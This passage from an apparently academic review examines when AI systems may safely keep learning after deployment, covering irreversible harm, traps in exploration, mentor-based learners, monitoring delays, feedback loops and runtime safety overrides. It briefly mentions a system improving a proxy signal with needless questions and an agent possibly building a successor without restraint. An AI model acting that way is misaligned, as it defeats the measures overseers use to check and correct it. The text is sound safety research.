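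This is a strong argument against approving a program once and never checking it again, but it doesn't show that the program should change itself. A hospital can monitor a frozen system continuously and ask for a reviewed update when its results get worse. Change control plans also remove some of the cost and delay of updates, although Babic and colleagues wanted regulators to rely less on such plans. Gerke and colleagues give an example that favours caution about any update. If a new version of an alarm warns doctors 15 minutes earlier than the old one, with the same accuracy, they may start to ignore it because the danger no longer follows soon after the warning.

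### Learning compared with reviewed updates

Permanent freezing is seldom the real alternative to continual learning. In a later business article, *When Machine Learning Goes Off the Rails*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues describe the choice as one between letting products evolve by themselves and locking them with periodic updates. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn, but they object that people decide when and how it happens, which limits the system to what people know. The dispute is then whether a person's approval is worth the delay it causes.

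A rough calculation shows that the delay matters more when a model's accuracy declines quickly. If a new version goes out every *T* days, and each takes *L* days to train and review, the data behind the version in use is between *L* and *L* + *T* days old, or *L* + *T*/2 on average. With quarterly updates and two weeks for training and review, the average is about 59 days. If a frozen model steadily loses one percentage point of accuracy a year, a learner that was always up to date would be about 0.16 points more accurate on average. If the loss is ten points a year, the difference is 1.6 points. Human review could not keep up with conditions at Lyft, which can change within hours.

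The Australian bed forecasts are consistent with this, since retraining twice as often brought no measurable gain. But Williams and colleagues retrained on all past data each time, so years of older records could have masked a recent change.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It reports 3,933 simulations with artificial data, network intrusions and loan defaults, in which a simple classifier either learned from every case or stayed frozen between retrainings. When the classifier learned from every case, none of the retraining policies made a practical difference. When it was frozen between retrainings, the choice of policy changed its accuracy after a shift in the data by 15 to 55 percentage points. Constant learning can evidently replace retraining under these conditions, but the conditions favored it. The constantly learning classifier received the right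 answer immediately after each prediction, nobody tried to poison its data, and the frozen classifier could retrain at most 20 times per run.

Automatic updates also cause failures, and Vela and colleagues call the decision whether to use them a "choice between two evils". They mention catastrophic forgetting and results that depend on a random starting point, and say such problems are why healthcare and other high-risk industries have mostly avoided automatic retraining.

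Both commercial successes come from tasks where a mistake usually does little harm. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and a rider who gets a bad match waits longer. Azagirre and colleagues write that this kind of learning is mostly confined to games, simulations and "relatively low-risk applications", though they hope others will use it for critical decisions. Insulin pumps that adapt to their wearer are a harder case. Neither success shows that continual learning would be acceptable where one error can injure someone.

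An experiment to show that automatic learning beats reviewed updates would need to give both the same starting model, the same reward and equally fresh data, and vary only whether a person approves each change. The reviewed updates should go out as fast as the reviewers can manage, since beating an annual update would prove little. The experiment should also last through at least one abrupt change, such as a new epidemic, and include attempts to poison the data the systems learn from. Comparing average performance might be enough for code suggestions. For a hospital alarm, the experimenters would also have to count the patients in danger whom each version missed, which could take years because such cases are rare.

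## Which harms can be undone, and why does that matter more for a learner?

The first criterion for putting a task off limits is whether people can undo the harm. A harm is *restorable* if someone can bring back the earlier state, as when an office recovers a deleted file from a backup. It is *compensable* if the earlier state is gone but someone can make up for the loss, as when a shop that charged a customer twice refunds the money and pays the overdraft fee. It is *permanent* if neither is possible. Death is the clearest case, but publishing a patient's records is also permanent, because nobody can make readers forget them. Losing a hand is permanent even if a court awards damages, because the money doesn't make up for the loss. Restorable and fully compensable harms count as reversible, provided the cost is acceptable.

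How reversible a harm is depends more on the particular effect than on the type of harm. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) ranks environmental harm as the hardest to reverse and physical harm third, but notes that minor injuries can heal. Knowing that a task is medical is therefore not enough to determine whether the harm it might cause can be undone.

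Restoring an earlier state exactly is also harder than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, studied AI agents that change files and databases, and set three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. They drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents use, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of them with help from an AI. Those 150 included all 31 tools whose effects the draft rated as exactly restorable, but Sufi gave only two of the 150 that rating. One reviewer who mostly approved an AI's suggestions can't settle which ratings are right, but the gap suggests that people will often disagree about whether an action can be undone.

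Repetition can make a harm harder to undo. Suppose a bank's system wrongly refuses a small firm a loan. If the bank notices within a week, it can grant the loan and the firm loses little. But if the system has learned to refuse every firm in one district, and the bank notices only after a year, some of those firms will have closed. Repeated mistakes can also exceed the capacity to repair them. A clinic that can recall 50 patients a week can recall 20 mistakenly discharged patients within a week, but recalling 6,000 would take more than two years, and some of those patients can't wait. A shared learner makes this more likely because it can pass one wrong lesson to every user within hours.

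Small risks of permanent harm also add up. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. If each decision carries a 0.01% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one is only about 37%. Most learning theory allows any number of mistakes as long as they become rare, but when harm is permanent, the total matters, and later good decisions can't reduce it.

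### Traps

All of this applies to frozen systems too, but a learner has a further problem. It sometimes has to try an action to find out what the action does, which researchers call exploration. A dispatch system that tries a new route and finds it slow loses a few minutes, while a surgical robot that tries a new cut may injure the patient.

A system that keeps learning can experiment unintentionally. Each time the hospital alarm's threshold rises, the alarm sounds for fewer readings, and nobody knows yet how that will affect patients.

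A *trap* is a state from which a system can no longer reach good outcomes. Much of the mathematics of reinforcement learning rules out traps by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that the system can get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) write in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that in an ergodic environment "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that researchers treat the assumption as a harmless technicality, although most physical systems violate it. A robot helicopter, for example, can't recover on its own after a crash. People take traps into account when they learn. A novice helicopter pilot flies low enough to land safely by switching off the machine, and a careful skier doesn't go down into a valley that has no lift.

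Moldovan and Abbeel let a system explore only while it keeps a way back. Someone may call the system home at an unpredictable moment, and a plan is acceptable if the system could then return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, say 99%. Marking certain places as forbidden isn't enough, because a step may be safe once and dangerous when repeated. A way back must also be known to the system, which might otherwise be unable to tell which of two roads leads back. Checking whether any acceptable plan exists can take an impractical amount of computing, so their method uses a stricter condition that is easier to check but rules out some safe plans. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies a similar idea, with less computing, to a rover that starts from places known to be safe and cautiously extends its map.

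How much such a guarantee is worth depends on what the designers include in the state. If the state of a delivery robot is only its position, the robot can knock over a pedestrian, drive home and still meet the condition. If the state includes the pedestrian's health, there may be no way back. (Barriers that keep a learner out of unsafe states altogether belong with the third criterion.)

### What guaranteed learning costs

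Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a two-action example to show that no learning method can avoid traps by itself. In one world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 every time, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. A learner that starts with no information can't tell which world it is in, so every method does badly in at least one of them.

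Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a broader result about agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. "Optimal" here means only doing as well as possible from wherever the agent now is, so an agent stuck in a trap meets the standard. The main assumption is that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings nearly maximal reward forever.

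Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. Roughly, an event is inaccessible once the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since a real-world agent that can't even destroy itself has lost much of its power to act.

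A hypothetical chemical plant shows why. Its controller earns 0.6 points a day out of a possible 1, and it has opened a certain valve four times without any benefit. Everything it has seen so far is consistent with a conceivable world in which the fifth opening brings 1 point every day forever. A controller that is guaranteed to become optimal in that world too has to open the valve again. If nothing happens, the same reasoning applies to the sixth opening, and so on without end. If each opening in the real plant has a 1% chance of causing an explosion, the plant has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 openings.

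The theorem covers any event that shows up in the agent's history of actions and observations, so the event could equally be a patient's death. But it describes what happens in unlimited time, and no commercial learner needs such a sweeping guarantee, so it doesn't predict that commercial learners will cause disasters. An agent can also stop exploring when the likely gain no longer justifies the risk. Cohen and colleagues show that AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs all computable explanations of its experience, may do this, and they consider it reasonable. But an agent that stops exploring may never discover a better way to work. A maker can't promise both that a learner will find the best behaviour wherever it is used and that it will do no permanent harm on the way, unless the learner can learn about the dangers from something other than its own trials.

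### Learners that ask for help

One such source is a person who already knows how to do the task safely. In Kosoy's method, the learner can hand any step to a human advisor and watch what the advisor does. The learner keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. If any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take the action the learner is considering, the learner delegates the step. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action, and that there are finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. Under these assumptions, if the learner plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on its expected total loss grows about a thousandfold, so the limit per step falls. The number of times it asks for help grows only about tenfold.

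Asking for help isn't enough in general. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that in the worst case, a learner that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. To guarantee safety, they assume that the mentor follows one of a class of rules simple enough to learn, and that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same risk as a 3 mm spot. Their learner acts alone when the situation resembles one it has asked about, and asks when it doesn't. As the period gets longer, both the learner's total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks approach zero.

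Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to learners that also have to perform well. Over *T* steps, their limits on the number of questions and on the total loss both grow in proportion to

*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

apart from logarithmic factors, where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors too, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions if one measurement is enough, 534,000 with ten measurements and 934,000 with a hundred. A learner that describes each patient by a hundred measurements would therefore ask about almost everything for a very long time. Starting it with existing data could reduce this considerably, but the method also needs to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current system can do. Plaut and colleagues write that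 their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

In the newest result, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design an agent that is wary of anything new. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it treats a reward of −*L*, a very large loss, as possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose by trying something new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected future reward drops to −1. With *L* at 1,000, a 0.2% chance of getting the worst reward from then on is enough to trigger this. If *L* is large enough, the agent never causes any event that a short program could recognise until a mentor has caused it. The share of steps that mentors control shrinks towards zero over time.

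Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several limits. No computer can run the agent exactly as they define it. The agent avoids harmless novelty, and it might build a successor without the same restraint. The mentors also have to be safe even in situations that the agent's earlier actions created.

Some experimental evidence supports asking. Cohen and colleagues tested an agent called Mentee in a small simulated grid where an agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every later step. Mentee left 6.7% of its steps to a mentor that knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. It outperformed both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves until they fell in. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) tested a less demanding precaution in simulations of a lunar rover's planning system. The planner applied a stricter rule to irreversible actions than to reversible ones.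 With accurate sensors, it took no hazardous action in 21,000 trials, even when all its records were false. A planner without the stricter rule took one in about 8% of trials. The rover's planner does not learn, but the result suggests that a designer can restrict irreversible actions and leave the rest fairly free.

In real tasks, the hardest condition to meet is having a mentor. A surgeon beside a robot can take over, but a heart implant that has to act within seconds at night has nobody to ask. If an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether". A mentor supervises the system's actions but doesn't approve changes to the system, so a system that asks for help is still a learner.

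### The value of waiting

The economists Arrow and Fisher reached a similar conclusion in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows what it is worth untouched. They showed that preserving it has extra value, even for owners who don't mind risk, because the owners can still develop it later but can't undo the development.

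Suppose a dam in a valley would be worth 100. The untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 40 or 140, with equal probability, so 90 on average. Owners who have to decide today should build. If they can wait a year, at a cost of 5, to learn the valley's value, they can build if it is 40 and keep the valley if it is 140. That gives them 120 on average, or 115 after the cost of waiting, which is 15 more than building at once.

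Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting the *quasi-option value*. It is 20 in this example, because owners who waited but learned nothing would build anyway and end up with 95. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the quasi-option value from the net advantage of waiting, which is 15 in this example.

The argument applies only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and, as the OECD stresses, there is a chance to learn more. A learner that expects better information later therefore has more reason to put off an irreversible action than a frozen system does. But if the only way to find out what a new drug dose does is to give it, waiting a year brings no new information. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to a patient whose tumour is growing.

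The same reasoning applies to the decision to switch learning on. A hospital that starts with a frozen system can test a learner on recorded cases, or let it make suggestions that nobody acts on, and switch it on later. If the hospital switches the learner on first, it can still go back to the frozen system, but by then the learner may have done permanent harm.

### Frozen systems also do permanent harm

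AI systems that are frozen, meaning they no longer learn, can also do irreversible harm. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives deleting records, sending messages and completing payments as examples of actions whose consequences can persist whatever the agent does next, and a frozen agent can do all of these. A frozen program that calculates doses with a wrong formula can kill patients. Cohen and colleagues admit that even Mentee, which leaves all its exploring to a mentor, could destroy itself by generalising badly from what it already believes.

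The objection is correct, so barring learners from a task doesn't make a frozen system fit for it. But freezing a system removes two sources of permanent harm, experiments and drift. A frozen system's test results also stay valid until conditions change, so a hospital can judge the remaining risk before accepting it.

Freezing a model could still do more harm than letting it learn. A frozen model that misses more drug-resistant infections each month does permanent harm because it doesn't adapt. A reviewed update is the natural remedy if it can arrive in time. If conditions change faster than anyone can review updates, and mistakes are permanent, neither a learning system nor a frozen one seems acceptable unless a person checks its decisions.

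### Rollback and repair

Rollback, which developers often offer as a safeguard for systems that keep learning, changes only the system and leaves the effects of its decisions in place. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes this distinction for language-model agents. Their internal record of a task can always be cut back to an earlier point, but their changes to the outside world can only partly be reversed. If a system learns by updating its weights, even rollback takes some preparation, because the developer needs a copy saved before the bad lesson and has to know when that lesson happened.

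Suppose the invoice checker described earlier learns in March to trust new suppliers, and the company discovers this in June. Engineers can restore the February version in minutes, but the company has already paid three months of bad invoices. To recover the money, it has to know which invoices the faulty versions let through. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside effect to the stored records that justified it, so that engineers who find a bad record have a limited list of effects to repair. Of the 435 works it covers, only 27 describe any rollback mechanism. When what the system learned is stored in its weights, there may be no single record to link to, and the company might have to recheck every invoice since February.

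Repair can also cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi tested a case in which an agent edits a file, a colleague then adds to it, and someone restores the copy saved before the agent's edit. Restoring the copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's work. Merging the versions worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved. Deleting a database table that an agent created can also erase an entry that someone else has added since, even though the database then looks just as it did before the agent acted.

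*Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes an interface that shows users, before a rollback, which steps it would reverse and which effects it can't undo. This is meant to prevent an "illusion of complete reversibility". Anyone assessing a learner should ask its maker for a similar list of what can and can't be undone.

A learner that has been rolled back may also learn the same wrong lesson again. The restored invoice checker will process the same kind of harmless invoices from new suppliers that misled it in March. If the company's records still mark the bad invoices as correctly paid, its training data may now include its own mistakes. Its learning should stay off until someone has corrected those records and changed the rule that produced the mistake.

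## How quickly and how truthfully must errors show up?

Rollback can begin only after somebody notices that a learner has gone wrong, and until then its mistakes accumulate. A simple sum estimates how many there will be:

wrong decisions before correction = decisions per day × added error rate × days until detection and rollback

Suppose a system makes 2,000 decisions a day and learns a bad lesson that raises its error rate by 0.5 percentage points, which means 10 more wrong decisions a day. The lesson causes 30 wrong decisions if the operator notices and rolls the system back after three days, and 7,300 if that takes two years.

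This assumes that the error rate jumps once and then stays constant, but a system that learns from a misleading signal may keep getting worse. If its error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points every day, the total number of wrong decisions grows with the square of the delay, from about one after three days to about 53,000 after two years.

The days in the sum include the feedback delay, the time needed to collect enough outcomes to tell a real change from bad luck, and the time the rollback takes. Collecting enough outcomes can take months even when each one is known immediately.

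### How long a monitor takes to notice

If a system usually makes ten mistakes a day, chance alone will produce fifteen or more about one day in twelve, so one such day is only weak evidence that the system has got worse. *Sequential monitoring* reassesses the accumulated evidence after every outcome. A standard method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), keeps a running score. After each outcome, the monitor divides the probability of that outcome if the system had got worse by its probability if nothing had changed, and adds the logarithm of the result to the score. The score never drops below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a set threshold.

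Suppose the monitor is set to detect a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 1%. A wrong decision is twice as likely after the change, so it adds ln 2 (about 0.69) to the score. A right decision is slightly less likely, so it subtracts about 0.005. At the old error rate the subtractions outweigh the additions and the score stays near zero, but at the new rate it climbs by about 0.0019 per decision on average.

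A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but slower detection. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023), the average delay, counted in decisions, is roughly

ln *γ* / *D*

where *γ* is the average number of decisions between false alarms and *D* is the average climb per decision after the change. No other rule with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay, so better software can't remove the wait. If the operator accepts one false alarm a year, *γ* is 730,000 and its logarithm is 13.5. The formula then gives these delays at 2,000 decisions a day:

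| Change in error rate | Days until the alarm | Added errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 1% | 3.5 | 35 |
| 0.05% to 0.1% | 35 | 35 |
| 0.005% to 0.01% | 350 | 35 |
| 0.5% to 0.6% | 71 | 143 |

When errors are ten times rarer, detecting that they have doubled takes ten times longer, because the evidence comes mostly from the errors themselves. About 35 extra errors occur before the doubling is detected, whether that takes half a week or a year. That may be acceptable if the errors are late parcels, but not if they are deaths.

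Small changes are also hard to detect, so slow drift can do more damage than a sudden failure. The rise from 0.5% to 0.6% adds only two wrong decisions a day, but it goes unnoticed for so long that it does four times as much damage as the larger jump.

All these figures are optimistic, since they assume that the monitor is tuned to the exact change that occurs and that every outcome is known immediately. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested the effect of late outcomes on a monitor for a simulated mental-health classifier that handles 300 cases a day. With immediate outcomes, the monitor raised an alarm soon after the classifier began to get worse. With delays of months to years, which are realistic in mental health, it raised none before the simulation ended. Monitors that tracked only the incoming data either raised no alarm or gave scattered alarms unrelated to the size of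 the change.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) had more success with a monitor that looks for disagreement between predictive models. It gave few false alarms when the data changed harmlessly, and they also tested it on a large set of hospital records. But they designed it to tell operators when a model needs retraining, and it is less clear how well it would detect that a model's latest learning had made it worse.

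### What delay costs the learner

Late feedback also slows the learner's improvement. Theorists measure this by *regret*, the reward that the best fixed strategy would have earned minus the reward that the learner earned. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay only adds to regret if outcomes follow fixed probabilities, but multiplies it if outcomes can change in any way, perhaps because an opponent chooses them. With fixed probabilities, late evidence is as useful as fresh evidence once it arrives.

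Their method for the harder case runs several copies of the learner. Each copy makes one decision and then waits for its outcome before it makes another. If at most *G* outcomes are outstanding at any time, the method needs *G* + 1 copies, and each learns from only its own share of the *n* decisions. The regret of a learner with immediate feedback typically grows with √*n*, so the copies together have a regret that grows with

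(*G* + 1) × √(*n* / (*G* + 1)) = √(*n*(*G* + 1))

At 2,000 decisions a day, a three-day delay leaves 6,000 outcomes pending and multiplies the limit on regret by about 77. A two-year delay multiplies it by about 1,200.

These are upper limits, and Joulani and colleagues don't know whether a better method could beat them when the learner sees only partial feedback. Later work such as *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) looks for ways to reduce the effect of delay when the loss function is suitably curved. Still, systems are usually allowed to learn in deployment because the world keeps changing, which is closer to the case where delay does more harm.

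### Outcomes that never arrive

In the cases so far, every outcome eventually arrived and was correct. Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if feedback is accurate, plentiful and linked to the right decisions, and *wicked* if feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell the story of a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for recognising typhoid early. The physician felt patients' tongues before making the diagnosis and spread the disease by hand, so the diagnosis always proved right. Seeing more patients would have strengthened the physician's confidence. Hogarth and colleagues note that larger samples may not help when the feedback is systematically wrong.

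Lending is a wicked learning environment because a lender can find out whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. It therefore never learns which of its refusals were mistakes. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Courts have it too, since a judge can't observe whether a defendant held in jail would have reoffended if released.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted applicants can take a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten belong to one group and one in ten to another. The model has a single adjustable number, which sets how much higher it rates the smaller group's chance of repaying. Training on every applicant's outcome would set the number to zero, so the model would treat the groups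 alike. But a lender that starts anywhere above zero accepts only the smaller group. All of them repay, so retraining pushes the number to its maximum. The lender then refuses 90% of its good customers, more confidently than before, and has no bad loans to reveal the mistake.

The example is contrived, because a model with only one number can't represent the fact that everybody repays. But the same thing can happen in practice to any group that a model persistently refuses. The group never enters the training data, so nothing corrects the model. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) calls this censoring. People do something similar when they drop an option after one bad result and never find out whether it was bad luck.

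Lenders commonly fill the gap by estimating how refused applicants would have behaved, which is called reject inference. This works only if accepted applicants are a good guide to refused ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections of this kind often fail. Valdrighi and colleagues instead train on the worst case consistent with what the lender knows about refused applicants. This limits how far the model can be from the right answer, but the limit is loose if the lender knows almost nothing about those applicants.

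The most direct remedy, which Chien and colleagues recommend, is to accept some applicants at random. A lender can afford a few loans it expects not to be repaid, but a court could hardly release defendants at random.

### Predictions that change what they predict

An outcome that arrives on time can still mislead if the prediction helped cause it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative*. In its example, a bank charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

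Suppose 10% of a group would default at the lowest interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real default rate. The bank starts by predicting 10%, and 15% default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, both figures approach 20%, where the prediction matches the default rate and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call this *performative stability*. At that point the bank's model is perfectly calibrated, but half of the defaults happen only because of the higher interest.

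If each point of predicted risk added more than one point of real risk, the predictions would keep rising until they hit a ceiling. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a unique stable model if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

Here *ε* measures how strongly the population responds to a change in the model. The other two constants depend on the loss function, which scores the model's errors. The constant *γ* (unrelated to the false-alarm figure above) measures how sharply the function curves around its lowest point, and *β* measures how abruptly its slope can change. If the response is stronger than this condition allows, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to online algorithms with low regret, however people respond, but in some of these cases no single stable model exists. Even a stable model can be harmful,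 as in the bank example.

When doctors act on a correct warning, they can prevent the outcome it predicted and so make the warning look wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors give fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the warning is recorded as a mistake. If 60 of every 100 flagged patients would have developed dangerously low blood pressure without treatment, and treatment prevents it in 50 of them, only 10 warnings appear correct instead of 60.

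Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect in simulations where the model's real performance never changed. Once its warnings had raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of warnings that were correct was about 65% below the true share, and the measured share of sick patients it caught was about 40% below the true share.

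A system that learns from these records without correcting for treatment will stop warning about the patients it has helped most. Staff then no longer treat such patients early, the patients collapse, and the next round of learning restores the warning. Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example in which the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so retraining alternates between the two predictions forever. Including older cases in the training data might reduce the swings, but the records would still be misleading.

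The opposite loop occurs when doctors withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives a transplant patient with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get one and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts that similar patients have no chance. The machines may have improved, but nobody finds out whether they could now save these patients.

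Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this second loop with the records of about 31,000 intensive care patients. They assumed that doctors believe every prediction of death, and that each patient wrongly predicted to die then dies and enters the training data as a correct prediction. A model updated every year did much better without the loop than one trained only on data from 1996 and 1997, but did worse than that model once the loop was included. False predictions of death rose fastest when the model was updated in small steps on only the newest data, which is the method closest to continual learning.

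Adam and colleagues describe this as a worst case, and the damage came more slowly when the simulated doctors trusted the model less. But an ordinary accuracy check might miss the damage. In one test, the AUROC stayed level while false predictions kept increasing. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a model can remain accurate after deployment and still do harm, while a drop in its ability to tell patients apart may be a sign that it is helping.

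A hospital can get unbiased figures by withholding the warnings from randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues object that once staff rely on the warnings, withholding them may endanger those patients. They propose instead estimating what would have happened without treatment. This method corrected the bias in their simulations, but it requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, and nobody can test whether an unrecorded factor has distorted that estimate.

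### What human experts need

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. Gary Klein spent years studying fire commanders who made good decisions almost at once, while Daniel Kahneman spent years documenting bad intuitions. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that real skill develops only where the environment offers reliable cues and people get enough practice and feedback to learn them.

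Experienced nurses can recognise a dangerous infection in a newborn before the blood test does, but the political experts in a long study by Philip Tetlock forecast distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Skill can also vary across one person's tasks, so an auditor may judge unpaid bills well but signs of fraud badly. Confidence is a poor guide to how accurate a judgment is. As a young assessor in the Israeli army, Kahneman remained sure of his judgments of officer candidates even after statistics showed they were almost worthless.

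This evidence doesn't fully apply to software. Kahneman and Klein also cite Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies, in which simple statistical formulas beat human judges almost every time, so a machine may well find regularities that people miss. But researchers had to know the outcomes to show that the formulas were better, and a lender can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, however much computing power it has.

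### What a task has to supply

A task is suitable for learning only if its outcomes cover the decisions that the system would otherwise never see tested, such as refusals. Someone also has to be able to separate those outcomes from the effects of the system's own predictions. And the outcomes have to arrive in time. The sum at the start of this section, turned round, gives the longest acceptable delay:

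days available = wrong decisions that can be tolerated / (decisions per day × added error rate)

If an office can find and correct 200 wrong decisions, and a bad lesson causes 10 a day, the office has 20 days before the errors exceed what it can correct. The monitor needs about 3.5 of those days, so outcomes have to arrive within about 16 days. If the harm is irreversible, the tolerable number of wrong decisions may be close to zero, and then even immediate feedback is too slow.

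Random checks can supply trustworthy outcomes, but they take longer to reveal a problem. Suppose the office can verify only 20 of its 2,000 decisions a day. Even if it lowers the alarm threshold so that false alarms still come once a year, it will need about 230 days to notice that the error rate has doubled from 0.5% to 1%. By then the system will have made about 2,300 more mistakes than it would have at the original rate.

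Operators may therefore prefer to learn from a faster signal, such as a missed first payment instead of a default, or a click instead of a reader's considered opinion. Some fast signals are good, like the glucose readings that guide an insulin pump. But somebody has to compare the fast signal with the outcome that matters, and do so again after the system has learned from it, because the system may improve the signal without improving the outcome, as Composer did with its needless questions. If nobody can observe the real outcome, even for a sample of decisions, this comparison is impossible, and the system should do the task with its learning switched off.

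## What can be guaranteed about a system that keeps changing?

The third criterion is whether a guarantee limits the harm, as the fixed ceiling of 140 did for the hospital alarm. Few tasks are simple enough for a cap on one number to work, so engineers and statisticians have developed more general guarantees. Each depends on assumptions and covers only some kinds of harm.

### Overriding the learner from outside

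A designer can let a controller learn freely and put a fixed component between it and the machine. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the *Simplex architecture*, which does this with three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a learner, normally runs the machine. A simple safe controller can halt the machine or hold it steady, and a monitor chooses which controller is in use. Engineers first used this arrangement to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software during operation, so it suits a controller that keeps changing.

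Engineers then have to prove only that the monitor and the safe controller work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this as a way to certify advanced controllers that can't meet current certification standards on their own. Even the safe controller can be hard to verify in advance, so in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) use checks during operation instead of proving it safe beforehand. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

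In the traditional design, the safe controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the neural controller, and retrains that controller online after it proposes an unsafe action.

*Shielding* applies the same idea to systems that choose among separate actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes shields that give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from and shields that replace its unsafe choices. Engineers compute a shield from a model of the surroundings and a formal statement of the hazard. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a simulated slippery grid that contains lava. The software generates the model from the simulator, calculates the risk of ever reaching the lava, and computes the shield once, before training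 starts. In a second grid, where an opponent tries to catch the learner, the shield assumes that the opponent always makes the worst possible move. Both examples are made easier by the simulator, which already labels the lava and the capture.

*Control barrier functions* correct the learner's commands gradually instead of switching it off. The engineer writes down a safety margin *h*, which is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a machine which starts safe stays safe if and only if *h* is never falling at the moment it reaches zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, present the modern condition, which applies at every moment:

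d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and rises with *h*. The margin can therefore shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero.

Suppose a learner drives a cart towards an obstacle *d* metres away at a speed of *v* metres per second, and the brakes can slow the cart by at most *b* = 2 metres per second every second. The distance alone would be a poor margin because the cart can't stop at once. A better one subtracts the stopping distance:

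*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

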